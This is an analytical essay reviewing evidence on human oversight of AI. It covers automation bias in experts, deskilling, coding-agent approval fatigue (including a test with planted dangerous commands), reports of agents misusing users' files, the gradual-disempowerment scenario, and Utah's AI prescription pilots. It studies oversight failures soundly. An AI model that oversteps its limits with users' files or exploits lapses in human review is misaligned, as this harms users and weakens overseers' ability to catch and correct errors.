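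However, the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. The experts never repeated their estimates without it, and someone who says 24 per cent one week could easily say 27 per cent two weeks later. A control group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

Rosbach and colleagues also estimated that, in their final estimates, the experts gave their own earlier judgement a weight of 0.55 and the AI's a weight of 0.44. Under time pressure, the weights were 0.50 and 0.48. The researchers treat this as anchoring, but giving useful advice nearly half the weight is close to what a sensible person would do. Their better evidence of a problem is that the experts still moved towards the AI's estimates when these were poor, although they moved less.

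Time pressure made the harmful reversals worse but not more frequent. The final estimates after these reversals averaged 19 points from the truth without the countdown and 28 points with it. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Experts who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, so a reviewer's confidence in a joint decision is weak evidence that she has questioned it.

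Another experiment, *AI Knows Best?* (2025), compared tutors with online crowdworkers on decisions about tutoring. When participants saw a wrong AI answer without an explanation, tutors followed it 66 per cent of the time and crowdworkers about 76 per cent. Both groups made more wrong decisions than people who saw no AI answer, so hiring people who know the field reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

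### Losing the skill to disagree

A reviewer who lets an AI do the work may gradually lose the ability to do it herself. Bainbridge saw that automation weakens operators' skills through disuse but leaves them responsible for the situations the machine can't handle, which are often the hardest. A pilot who rarely flies by hand, for example, may have to take over in a storm.

In the model, a less skilled clerk catches fewer errors, which also makes checking less worthwhile. Suppose the AI gets 0.8 per cent of decisions wrong. If the clerk catches 80 per cent of errors, each $2 check saves $3.20 on average, so she checks, and 16 of the 80 errors in 10,000 cases get through. If her catch rate falls to 40 per cent, each check saves only $1.60, so she stops checking. All 80 errors then get through, and she gets even less practice.

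The best-known recent evidence comes from a colonoscopy study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which looked at examinations done without AI at four centres in Poland. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4 per cent in the three months after. That is a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate. Bengio and colleagues cite the study but give the drop as about 6 per cent.

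That would be a serious loss, but the study compared two periods and was not a randomised experiment. Once the AI had arrived, doctors used it for some patients and not others, and the patients they examined without it may have had fewer adenomas to find. The doctors may also have been busier. A comparison with similar centres that never introduced AI would have helped separate these explanations.

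Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors might have kept their skill but become used to a system that draws a box around anything suspicious, and so searched less actively on days when it was off. That habit could disappear after a few weeks without AI, whereas a lost skill would take retraining to recover. Patients examined in the meantime would be worse off either way, but a hospital would need to know which problem it had in order to fix it.

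Evidence from education shows cause more clearly, but it concerns people who are still learning. Qadir and Mumtaz describe an experiment from the Wharton business school in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, but then scored 17 per cent worse on an exam without AI than students who had never had it. The students who used AI may never have acquired the skill. The result is worrying for offices that now train new clerks on cases an AI has already drafted, but it is little evidence about clerks who learned the job before the AI arrived.

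Bengio and colleagues also cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools scored lower on a scale of critical thinking. The participants rated their own habits, and people who dislike effortful thinking may simply use AI more. Bengio and colleagues call this research "nascent". It is reasonable to expect some loss of skill from long disuse, but nobody has yet shown how fast it happens to experienced reviewers of AI.

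### Reviewers who like AI

A general liking for AI may also make a reviewer less careful. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 crowdworkers check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables in company reports. Each person saw ten figures that supposedly came from an AI and marked each one correct or incorrect. The researchers had planted the errors and measured performance on the last seven figures, four of which were wrong.

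A week earlier, 1,230 of these people had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI and automation. Those with more favourable attitudes missed more errors. The sceptics rejected more correct figures, but they caught enough additional errors to be more accurate overall. The pattern held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task.

Nobody can randomly assign people an attitude, so something else may explain why the sceptics did better. They might have been more careful in general, for instance, or more used to reading tables. Making people more sceptical therefore might not make them more accurate. The people who had not taken the survey performed much like the enthusiasts, which suggests that an organisation that hires crowdworkers in the usual way won't get many sceptics.

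The experiment also tested three randomly assigned factors. For one of them, half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants objected less often, as one would expect if people avoid extra work, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68 per cent, compared with 66 per cent for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. Whether the extra step did harm depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to reject a correct figure. Missing an error could be much worse in a benefits office, where someone might wrongly lose their benefits as a result.

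The other two changes had no clear effect. One was whether the first three figures were all correct or all wrong. People in other experiments lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, but nobody told these participants that the figures were wrong, so some may not have noticed. The second change was a bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants.

People's ability to recognise an error mattered far more than any of this. They caught 82 per cent of figures with a wrong digit but only 31 per cent of those that broke a rule about what to count. A reviewer who doesn't understand the rule will miss the error whatever she thinks of AI. People also spent about as long on wrong figures as on right ones, so they apparently never suspected many of the errors.

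### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals who have the final say will stop an AI from discriminating. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each person made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

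The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. Deciders earned more if the person they chose had done more sums or repaid more. Some decided alone. Others received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, or from a "generic" one that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told deciders who had the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

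Participants were as likely to follow the fair AI as the generic one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. But the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias. Participants' own preferences influenced their choices just as much with either AI as with none.

Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion and no automation bias. But a small influence on each decision can still change the overall result if it is always in the same direction. Suppose an employer makes 1,000 choices between a man and a woman, and would choose 520 women without AI. If the AI's advice changes one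 choice in 20, each time from a woman to a man, the employer would choose 470 women.

The payment may have encouraged participants to accept the discrimination. They earned money for picking good performers and nothing for being fair, and the generic AI was more accurate than the fair one on the data the researchers used to build them. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out.

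EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination". That conclusion is fair for professionals whose pay depends on performance, as it often does outside the laboratory. But the researchers had already told participants about the AI's bias, so the experiment mostly tested whether they were willing to overrule a biased AI. It does not show how well people would do if their main task were to find and stop discrimination.

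### Reviewers who trust too little

Professionals often reject good advice, which complicates the idea that they are becoming too trusting. Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have been right 85 per cent of the time if they had always followed the better AI, but they managed 74 per cent. Collins remarks that, if anything, they relied on it too little. Recruiters whose AI was right more than 99 per cent of the time knew this, but still went against it in about 15 per cent of cases. Most professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have earned more by always following either AI. Rosbach and colleagues' pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first judgement, whether or not the AI was right.

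These people were not necessarily good at catching errors. The pathologists changed their answers to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 readings, and the AI was wrong in more than half of those 67.

In Dell'Acqua's model, underestimating the AI can only improve decisions, because a distrustful recruiter investigates more and always finds the truth. His experiment suggests why this rarely happens in practice. Recruiters without AI were right 72 per cent of the time, so those who chose their own judgement over an 85 per cent accurate recommendation were usually choosing the worse guess.

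All of these experiments also compare different people, or the same people on a few occasions, and most participants worked with the AI for an hour or less. None followed reviewers for months as they came to trust a system that was nearly always right. The experiments therefore don't show whether the benefits clerk in her third year is more likely to have stopped checking or to have learned which drafts to doubt.

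## Do people who supervise AI agents still check them?

Many people who supervise AI agents still check them, but they check fewer individual steps as they gain experience, and most miss errors that researchers plant. The best evidence comes from programmers, who were the first large group to supervise AI agents every day. A programmer both uses the agent and checks its work. Unlike the benefits clerk, she usually decides how much to check, and she suffers some of the consequences when an error gets through.

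### Approving actions and reviewing code

A programmer gives a coding agent a task, such as repairing a login page, and the agent reads files, edits them, runs commands and checks the results until it finishes or gets stuck. Before some of these steps, it shows her the action it proposes and waits for her to approve or reject it. On its original default settings, Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, asked before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). OpenAI explains that users of Codex, its rival agent, can approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session.

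She can also switch to automatic approval, which moves her from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The agent then keeps working without asking for her approval, but she can interrupt it.

People who supervise AI agents have a lot to approve. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it, so they are often asked to approve choices they did not make.

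Reviewing finished code is a separate check from approving an agent's actions. A programmer can reread the code, test it and reject it the next day. When she approves an action, she has to predict its effect, usually in the middle of other work. Some effects never appear in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, give the examples of a command that deletes data and a file read that exposes a secret.

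### More automatic approval and more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how people's supervision of Claude Code differs with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Users with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. (A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

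Anthropic takes this as a sign that users move from approving each action to monitoring the agent as they gain experience. A new user who approves each action can reject a bad one, so she rarely needs to interrupt. An experienced user lets the agent run and interrupts when something goes wrong.

These figures could also reflect a lapse in supervision. People may tire of the requests, switch them off and check on the agent only when it takes too long. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they set harder tasks. Its list of reasons for interrupting shows that many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

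Switching to automatic approval is unlikely to explain the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose people interrupt one fixed share of turns when they approve by hand and another when approval is automatic, and that automatic approval accounts for the same share of turns as of sessions. People would then have to interrupt 1 per cent of turns when approving by hand and 21 per cent when approval is automatic for a move from 20 to 40 per cent automatic approval to raise interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent. That is possible, but it seems more likely that the tasks or the users also differed.

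The users almost certainly did differ. Anthropic counted only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the February report had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have wanted automatic approval from the start.

Other figures in the report fit either interpretation. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have been watching less, or the agent may have needed less correction. Among companies that build their own agents on Anthropic's models, a human was involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. People seem to be less involved where mistakes are harder to foresee, but approving every step of a long task is also less practical.

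Short turns are easy to monitor, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, which is longer than the half hour for which Bainbridge says people can keep an effective watch.

To tell whether users of automatic approval are still monitoring the agent, a company would need to know what the agent was doing when they interrupted it and when they didn't. Users who are monitoring should interrupt far more often in turns where the agent is making a mistake, and soon after the mistake begins. If users have stopped paying attention, their interruptions should have little to do with mistakes, and they should discover damage later. The company would also have to follow the same people over time and compare tasks of similar difficulty.

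Wu and colleagues suggest testing whether developers who watch the agent's output read approval requests less closely. If they do, some of their attention has moved from the requests to the output, but if people who stop reading requests also stop watching the output, they are no longer supervising the agent.

### When people approve by hand

People who keep approval requests switched on don't necessarily read them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accepted 93 per cent of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August 2026, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off.

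A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a routine command does.

A better test is to plant a request that people ought to refuse. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

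Fatigue would produce this decline, but the checking-cost model also predicts it for people who have learned that requests are nearly always harmless. The decline may be exaggerated if the testers who got through many requests were the ones who clicked fastest. Testers may also have been less careful than they would be with their own projects, because a deleted file in the test environment would not have harmed them. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful.

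Anthropic had an interest in humans scoring low, because it published the result when announcing that an automated check would replace manual approval as the default on most plans from 14 August. In a blog post about the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that confirmation fatigue is real but asks for more independent verification of the company's security claims.

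The new default will also make later usage data harder to interpret. Before August, users had to change a setting to stop approving each action, so making that change was some evidence of trust. Now they can stop without changing any settings.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice is useful only if reviewers read the approval requests much more attentively than the testers did.

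### Finished code that looks right

People might do better with finished code, which they can examine at their own pace. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks and a coding agent whose mistakes the researchers controlled. In each round of three tasks, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a hidden defect that passed the automatic checks, and one that visibly failed them. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, edit it, run it on their own examples or question the agent before handing it in.

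They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were nearly as confident in the programs they had failed to fix as in those they had fixed.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did at least one check beyond the compulsory one. But in 23 cases their checks were generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's program added up a member's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

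In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, but in five of these they didn't realise what it meant. These participants were looking, so they missed the defect mainly because they didn't recognise the signs of it. A reminder to pay attention would have done little to help someone who didn't know what to test.

Beginners in Python fixed 17 per cent of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced ones 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to how many they fixed. That weakens the idea that Anthropic's experienced users interrupt more because practice has taught them to notice problems, but a sample of 36 could easily be too small to detect a modest benefit.

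Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at what happened after a visible failure. When the next task contained a hidden defect, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. This suggests that a failure makes people more vigilant but that a single success can undo the effect. If so, a reliable agent is especially hard to supervise, because a long run of successes follows almost every failure.

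The numbers are very small, however. The 11 tasks came from six people and the 24 from twelve. Even if every task were independent, 1 in 11 would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 41 per cent, and 12 in 24 with one as low as 29 per cent. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants fixing 8 per cent of the defects in one and 75 per cent in another. The difference between 1 in 11 and 12 in 24 remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. But across all the hidden defects, participants fixed about two-fifths both of those that came before a visible failure and of those that came after.

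Participants caught 10 of 36 hidden defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after seeing how their first three programs had done. They may have learned to check better, or just to expect traps. One participant said that failing a task they had felt good about "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Programmers at work seldom learn so quickly what they missed.

The study also shows why activity, such as typing, is a poor measure of supervision. Participants who fixed a defect spent about 62 per cent of the task without typing, probably because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it.

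### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found little sign that those who reviewed an agent's code carefully also read its approval requests carefully. They asked how often people approved seven kinds of action without close review, from running destructive commands to using the internet. Of the 105 developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the others. The difference was not statistically significant.

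The 61 per cent includes anyone who met the description for at least one kind of request. A developer who studies every request except those to look something up online would count, and she may be right not to study those. Respondents were more careful with sensitive files, but 21 per cent still often let the agent read secrets or other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36 per cent who often let it use the internet and outside tools without close review.

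Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to read requests less closely. Wu and colleagues found no sign that these developers compensated with other safeguards, such as restricting what the agent could access. This counts somewhat against the idea that people give up one kind of check because they have strengthened another. However, the survey did not measure how well people monitored the agent while it worked, and 57 per cent of respondents said they watched its output and intervened when necessary.

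Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make people more careful either. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. It may exist because people who work more intensively with agents both hear about more incidents and have more requests to review, and presumably not because hearing about incidents makes them careless.

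The answers are self-reports, and the researchers kept only 203 of 583 submissions after removing duplicates, suspiciously fast responses and other doubtful ones. Strict screening was sensible for a paid online survey, but it may have excluded some genuine developers who answer quickly and perhaps also approve agents' actions quickly.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, about 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them and 21 per cent said they approved by default. (People could choose more than one answer.) A third said they had become less careful over time. The 48 per cent seems high given that fewer than 14 per cent of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. The two groups are different, but people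 probably overestimate how carefully they read, and some careful readers may not recognise the danger.

The survey also suggests that some people monitor their agents at some times and not at others. Of the 107 respondents, 74 said they interrupt or redirect the agent while it works and 43 said they let it run with little active monitoring, so at least ten said both. Seventy per cent said they watch more closely when the work is important or risky. One interviewee said that, with three hours to deliver something, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it.

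Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a stable preference. A programmer who clicks "approve" 200 times may only want to get on with her work. If a company takes those approvals as evidence that she prefers fewer checks, it could remove a check that she would want to keep if she thought about it.

Public complaints give some idea of what happens when approval fails. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing people's files between February 2024 and March 2026. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, in 31 the agent's request for approval did not tell the user enough to judge it, and some involved both problems.

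The 80 cases are 28 per cent of the reports, and Claude Code users used automatic approval in 20 to 40 per cent of sessions. So although automatic approval played a part in many incidents, these figures don't show that it makes one more likely. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 different products and people mostly write about dramatic losses. They have little reason to post about a request they read in time and refused.

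More attention would not solve the problem of the 31 uninformative requests. A request usually shows the command the agent will run if approved, and a short, ordinary-looking command can start a script that changes many files. OpenAI likewise reports that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both. A rested user might read the next request more carefully, but she would still have to guess which files will change if the request doesn't make that clear.

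## Can preference for AI remove the human check altogether?

Preference for AI can help remove human checks from particular services, because providers have a commercial reason to drop human review when customers like a service without it. In the clearest cases so far, though, companies and officials were more responsible for the removal than public demand was. The idea that the same process could remove human checks from society as a whole is much more speculative.

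### From a popular service to a missing check

Suppose a bank introduces an AI that decides on small-shop loans in a minute, and most shopkeepers choose it over a loan officer. Good evidence supports this first step of the argument, since large numbers of robotaxi passengers and job applicants have picked an AI when they had a real choice.

The loan officers then become more expensive per customer. Suppose they cost $2 million a year, plus $50 per application. With 40,000 applications a year, the bank spends $100 on each. If 30,000 shopkeepers switch to the AI, each remaining application costs $250. If the bank passes that on and only 2,000 stay, each costs $1,050. Those 2,000 may want a human just as much as before, but other people's choices have made one too expensive for them. This step is based more on arithmetic than on data. It depends on how much of the cost is fixed, and banks could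 avoid some of the fixed cost by sharing staff.

Suppose also that an officer still has to sign every loan the AI approves. A shopkeeper who waited a minute for the AI now waits three days for a signature, and the bank starts to see the officer as a delay. Some evidence supports this step. In the Philippine hiring experiment, the wait for a recruiter's decision used up the time the AI interviewer had saved. Anthropic has dropped manual approval as the default for its coding agent on most plans. The bank also recruits its reviewers from its loan officers, so as the loan desk shrinks, fewer people learn to recognise a bad loan.

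Finally, voters and officials stop defending the human signature, and the bank drops it. The evidence on this step is mixed. Some governments have loosened requirements for a human decision, while others have created new rights to reach a person.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states the argument most fully and extends it from single services to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that people influence these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting a company, and also simply because the systems need their work. For example, a government that depends on taxes from wages has a reason to educate its citizens, and it is limited in what it can demand of its soldiers because they might refuse an order.

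If AI does most of the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed. The influence they exert deliberately weakens too, because people without wages have less to spend and can't usefully strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them.

All of this could happen without an AI seeking power or disobeying its owner. A company that keeps strict human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could closely oversee AI labour at full scale, because it would be too fast and complex. Officials might need another AI to review an AI's decisions. Firms and workers may stop investing in human skills as soon as they expect AI to take over a task, which would leave fewer competent reviewers even before AI takes it over.

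State payments could support people whom the economy no longer needs, but they would also give the state more power over those people just as it stops depending on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because the solution to one problem relies more on another institution that faces the same pressures.

Customers' preference for AI is only one of these pressures. A bank may replace its loan officers because the AI is cheaper, even if shopkeepers complain. Preference matters because it weakens opposition. Many of the people who might defend the human step benefit from its removal, and each of them may be choosing well. A shopkeeper who takes the quick loan gets what she wants and suffers almost none of the harm to people who still need a loan officer.

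Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. He argues that people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and fight back, and that a society is unlikely to slide towards catastrophe without serious conflict. He borrows an image from the history of warfare, in which a technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

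That is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but Kulveit and colleagues do address why people wouldn't notice and coordinate. They argue that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence policy and public opinion, and that states with AI police could suppress protest. Jedlička doesn't show that resistance would succeed either. He lists lock-in among the mechanisms that shape how societies adopt technology. A bank that has dismissed its loan officers, for example, can't quickly bring them back.

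Another objection is that people can lose relative influence without becoming worse off. Shopkeepers might prefer a world with cheap loans and excellent medicine even if they had less say in how it worked. Kulveit and colleagues accept that living standards might not fall in the milder version of their scenario, but they count the loss of control as a harm in itself. People who value self-government for its own sake will agree. Those who care mainly about welfare will want to know how likely the harsher version is, in which people struggle to afford food or energy.

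AI systems built to accept correction would help a society that had already decided to reverse course, but they would do less to bring about that decision. Each AI could obey its owner perfectly while competition kept any owner from restoring the human step on their own.

The evidence is strongest for the pressure on individual companies. The claim that states would neglect citizens they no longer needed rests on an analogy with oil states, and the claim that the loss would be irreversible is conjecture. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures showing that labour's share of US output has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century, so the central economic change they fear had not yet appeared in that data.

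### Prescriptions without a doctor's signature

The best-documented recent case of a state waiving a required human step is in Utah. American law limits prescribing to licensed professionals, but Utah runs a "regulatory sandbox" in which officials can waive laws for AI companies (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). In January 2026 the company Doctronic began using an AI there to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the AI can't issue new prescriptions, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

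Utah has waived the law, but a licensed practitioner must still authorise every request in the first phase. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) says this phase covers 250 patients. Seven months after the launch, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still in the loop.

Accounts of the second phase differ. The pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems says that all the AI's decisions for the next 1,000 patients are reviewed after they are made, while Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check 10 per cent of cases. The third phase relies on checks of random samples. In any phase, pharmacists can refer a renewal to a Doctronic doctor.

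In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. When that doctor wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of the cases where the AI recommended it. If 1,000 requests followed this pattern, the AI would recommend 720 renewals, including about 22 that neither doctor found appropriate. Doctors who check every request before authorising it can stop all 22. If they checked only a random 10 per cent, they would see about two of the 22, possibly only after the patient had the drug.

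The 22 may not be dangerous. Utah's AI office says that nobody has reported a serious safety incident, and that Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Waiting for a doctor can also harm a patient if she runs out of blood-pressure tablets in the meantime. Sampling is a reasonable way to learn how often the AI errs, but it won't stop most of the errors.

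The 91 per cent agreement rate is also weaker evidence for removing the doctors than it looks. The doctors worked for Doctronic and were reviewing an AI's recommendation, and reviewers tend to drift towards an answer they have already seen. The high agreement could mean that the AI is good or that the doctors rarely questioned it, so careless review can produce the figures used to justify ending review. Utah has begun an independent review, which will be more informative if its doctors decide each case before seeing the AI's recommendation.

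The AI may also become less cautious. It declined to renew in 28 per cent of cases, and doctors thought it overly cautious in 31 per cent of those. Doctronic says it can "tune the system" to approve more. That would spare some patients a delay, but it could also produce more wrong renewals just as doctors stop reviewing each one.

Doctronic proposed the programme and state officials approved it before any patient had used it, and evidence of patients' preferences came only later. The company says repeat use is "off the charts", but a doctor still authorised every renewal in the first phase, so these patients haven't shown that they would accept a renewal without a doctor's authorisation.

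Other officials defended the human step. Eleven members of Utah's medical licensing board wrote to ask the state to halt the pilot programme, which the board had learned of from the news. The state continued the pilot and set up a joint working group with the board. The federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

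In October, within nine months of allowing AI to renew prescriptions, Utah approved an AI from Nolla Health that writes first prescriptions for acne, at prices starting from $4.99 a month. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the pilot has three stages of physician review. The state added two more pilots at about the same time, for refills and for pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026).

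### What the law demands

European law protects human checks more firmly than Utah's sandbox does, but it leaves large gaps. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions automation bias but doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. Companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and the oversight required depends on the risk and context. For some systems, a person who watches and can intervene may be enough. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

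Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026 to uses such as hiring, credit and public benefits, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they agreed to postpone it to 2 August 2028. A benefits office that uses AI today doesn't have to comply with Article 14 yet.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not cover decisions that a contract requires, a law authorises or the person has explicitly consented to. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people can still demand that a human intervene, give their side and contest the result.

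The word "solely" weakens the rule, because an organisation might escape it by having a clerk click "approve". The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Since February 2026, a law passed in 2025 has allowed most fully automated decisions as long as people can obtain human intervention afterwards, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records.

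Customers have gained new rights to reach a person. Since June 2026, EU rules have let people who buy financial services online ask for a human when the seller uses a tool such as a chatbot. In December 2025, Spain passed a law that entitles customers of large companies and basic services to speak to a person, and gave companies a year to adapt. These laws are evidence against the idea that officials stop defending the human check once AI is popular. But they guarantee only someone to talk to, which helps little if the employee can only read out the AI's decision.

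### Rules that people cannot carry out

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that requirements for human oversight can do harm even when organisations obey them. In "The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms" (2022), he compared what 41 policies expected of people with research on what people can do, and concluded that people are generally unable to perform the oversight assigned to them. The policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism of its algorithm by saying that a human makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that human.

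Evidence that reviewers miss most planted errors supports the first half of his argument. The second half is harder to test, because testing it requires knowing which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise a human check.

Green would make an agency justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both to public review. A benefits office that couldn't show that its clerks catch errors would have to change the system or give it up. But a government that quoted only his criticism could drop the clerks and keep the algorithm, which he doesn't propose.

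In 2023, the legal scholar Johann Laux accepted that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, but treated this as a problem of institutional design. He argued that the law should build in distrust of overseers, much as democracies do with officials. He also distinguished people who help make a decision from people who correct it afterwards. Evidence that clerks are bad at approving drafts needn't mean they are bad at hearing appeals, where a claimant can point out what the AI got wrong.

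A human check may also be valuable to the person it protects even if it doesn't raise average accuracy. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises debates about oversight for centring on the professional who uses the AI, and argues that the person subject to the decision should have room to question and reshape it. A claimant who can explain her gap in employment to someone with the power to act gains something that an accuracy score may not capture. This supports a right to be heard by a person, but it doesn't justify having a clerk sign drafts the claimant never sees.

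### What people say they want

Many people say they want to keep a human in place when asked directly. Wilson (2026), in *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey*, reports a November poll of 1,000 people in Toronto, where Waymo had begun testing the month before. Sixty-four per cent supported tests with a human driver in the car, but 36 per cent supported paid rides without one and 51 per cent opposed them.

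The poll also asked which ride people would take. When both cost $20 and arrived at the same time, 71 per cent chose the car with a driver and 15 per cent chose Waymo. When Waymo was $5 cheaper, nearly 60 per cent still chose the driver, but Waymo's share rose to 27 per cent. These choices were hypothetical, and most respondents can't have tried the service at home. Passengers in San Francisco have shown that real behaviour can differ greatly from such answers. Still, the $5 discount nearly doubled Waymo's share, which fits the idea that people who prefer a human will give one up if the human costs more.

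At least 21 per cent of respondents supported allowing driverless rides but didn't choose one at the same price, so people can evidently tolerate a service they don't want for themselves. Obi's riders, by contrast, liked cars without drivers but wanted humans to monitor them remotely. A government that took ridership as opposition to human oversight would misread riders like these.

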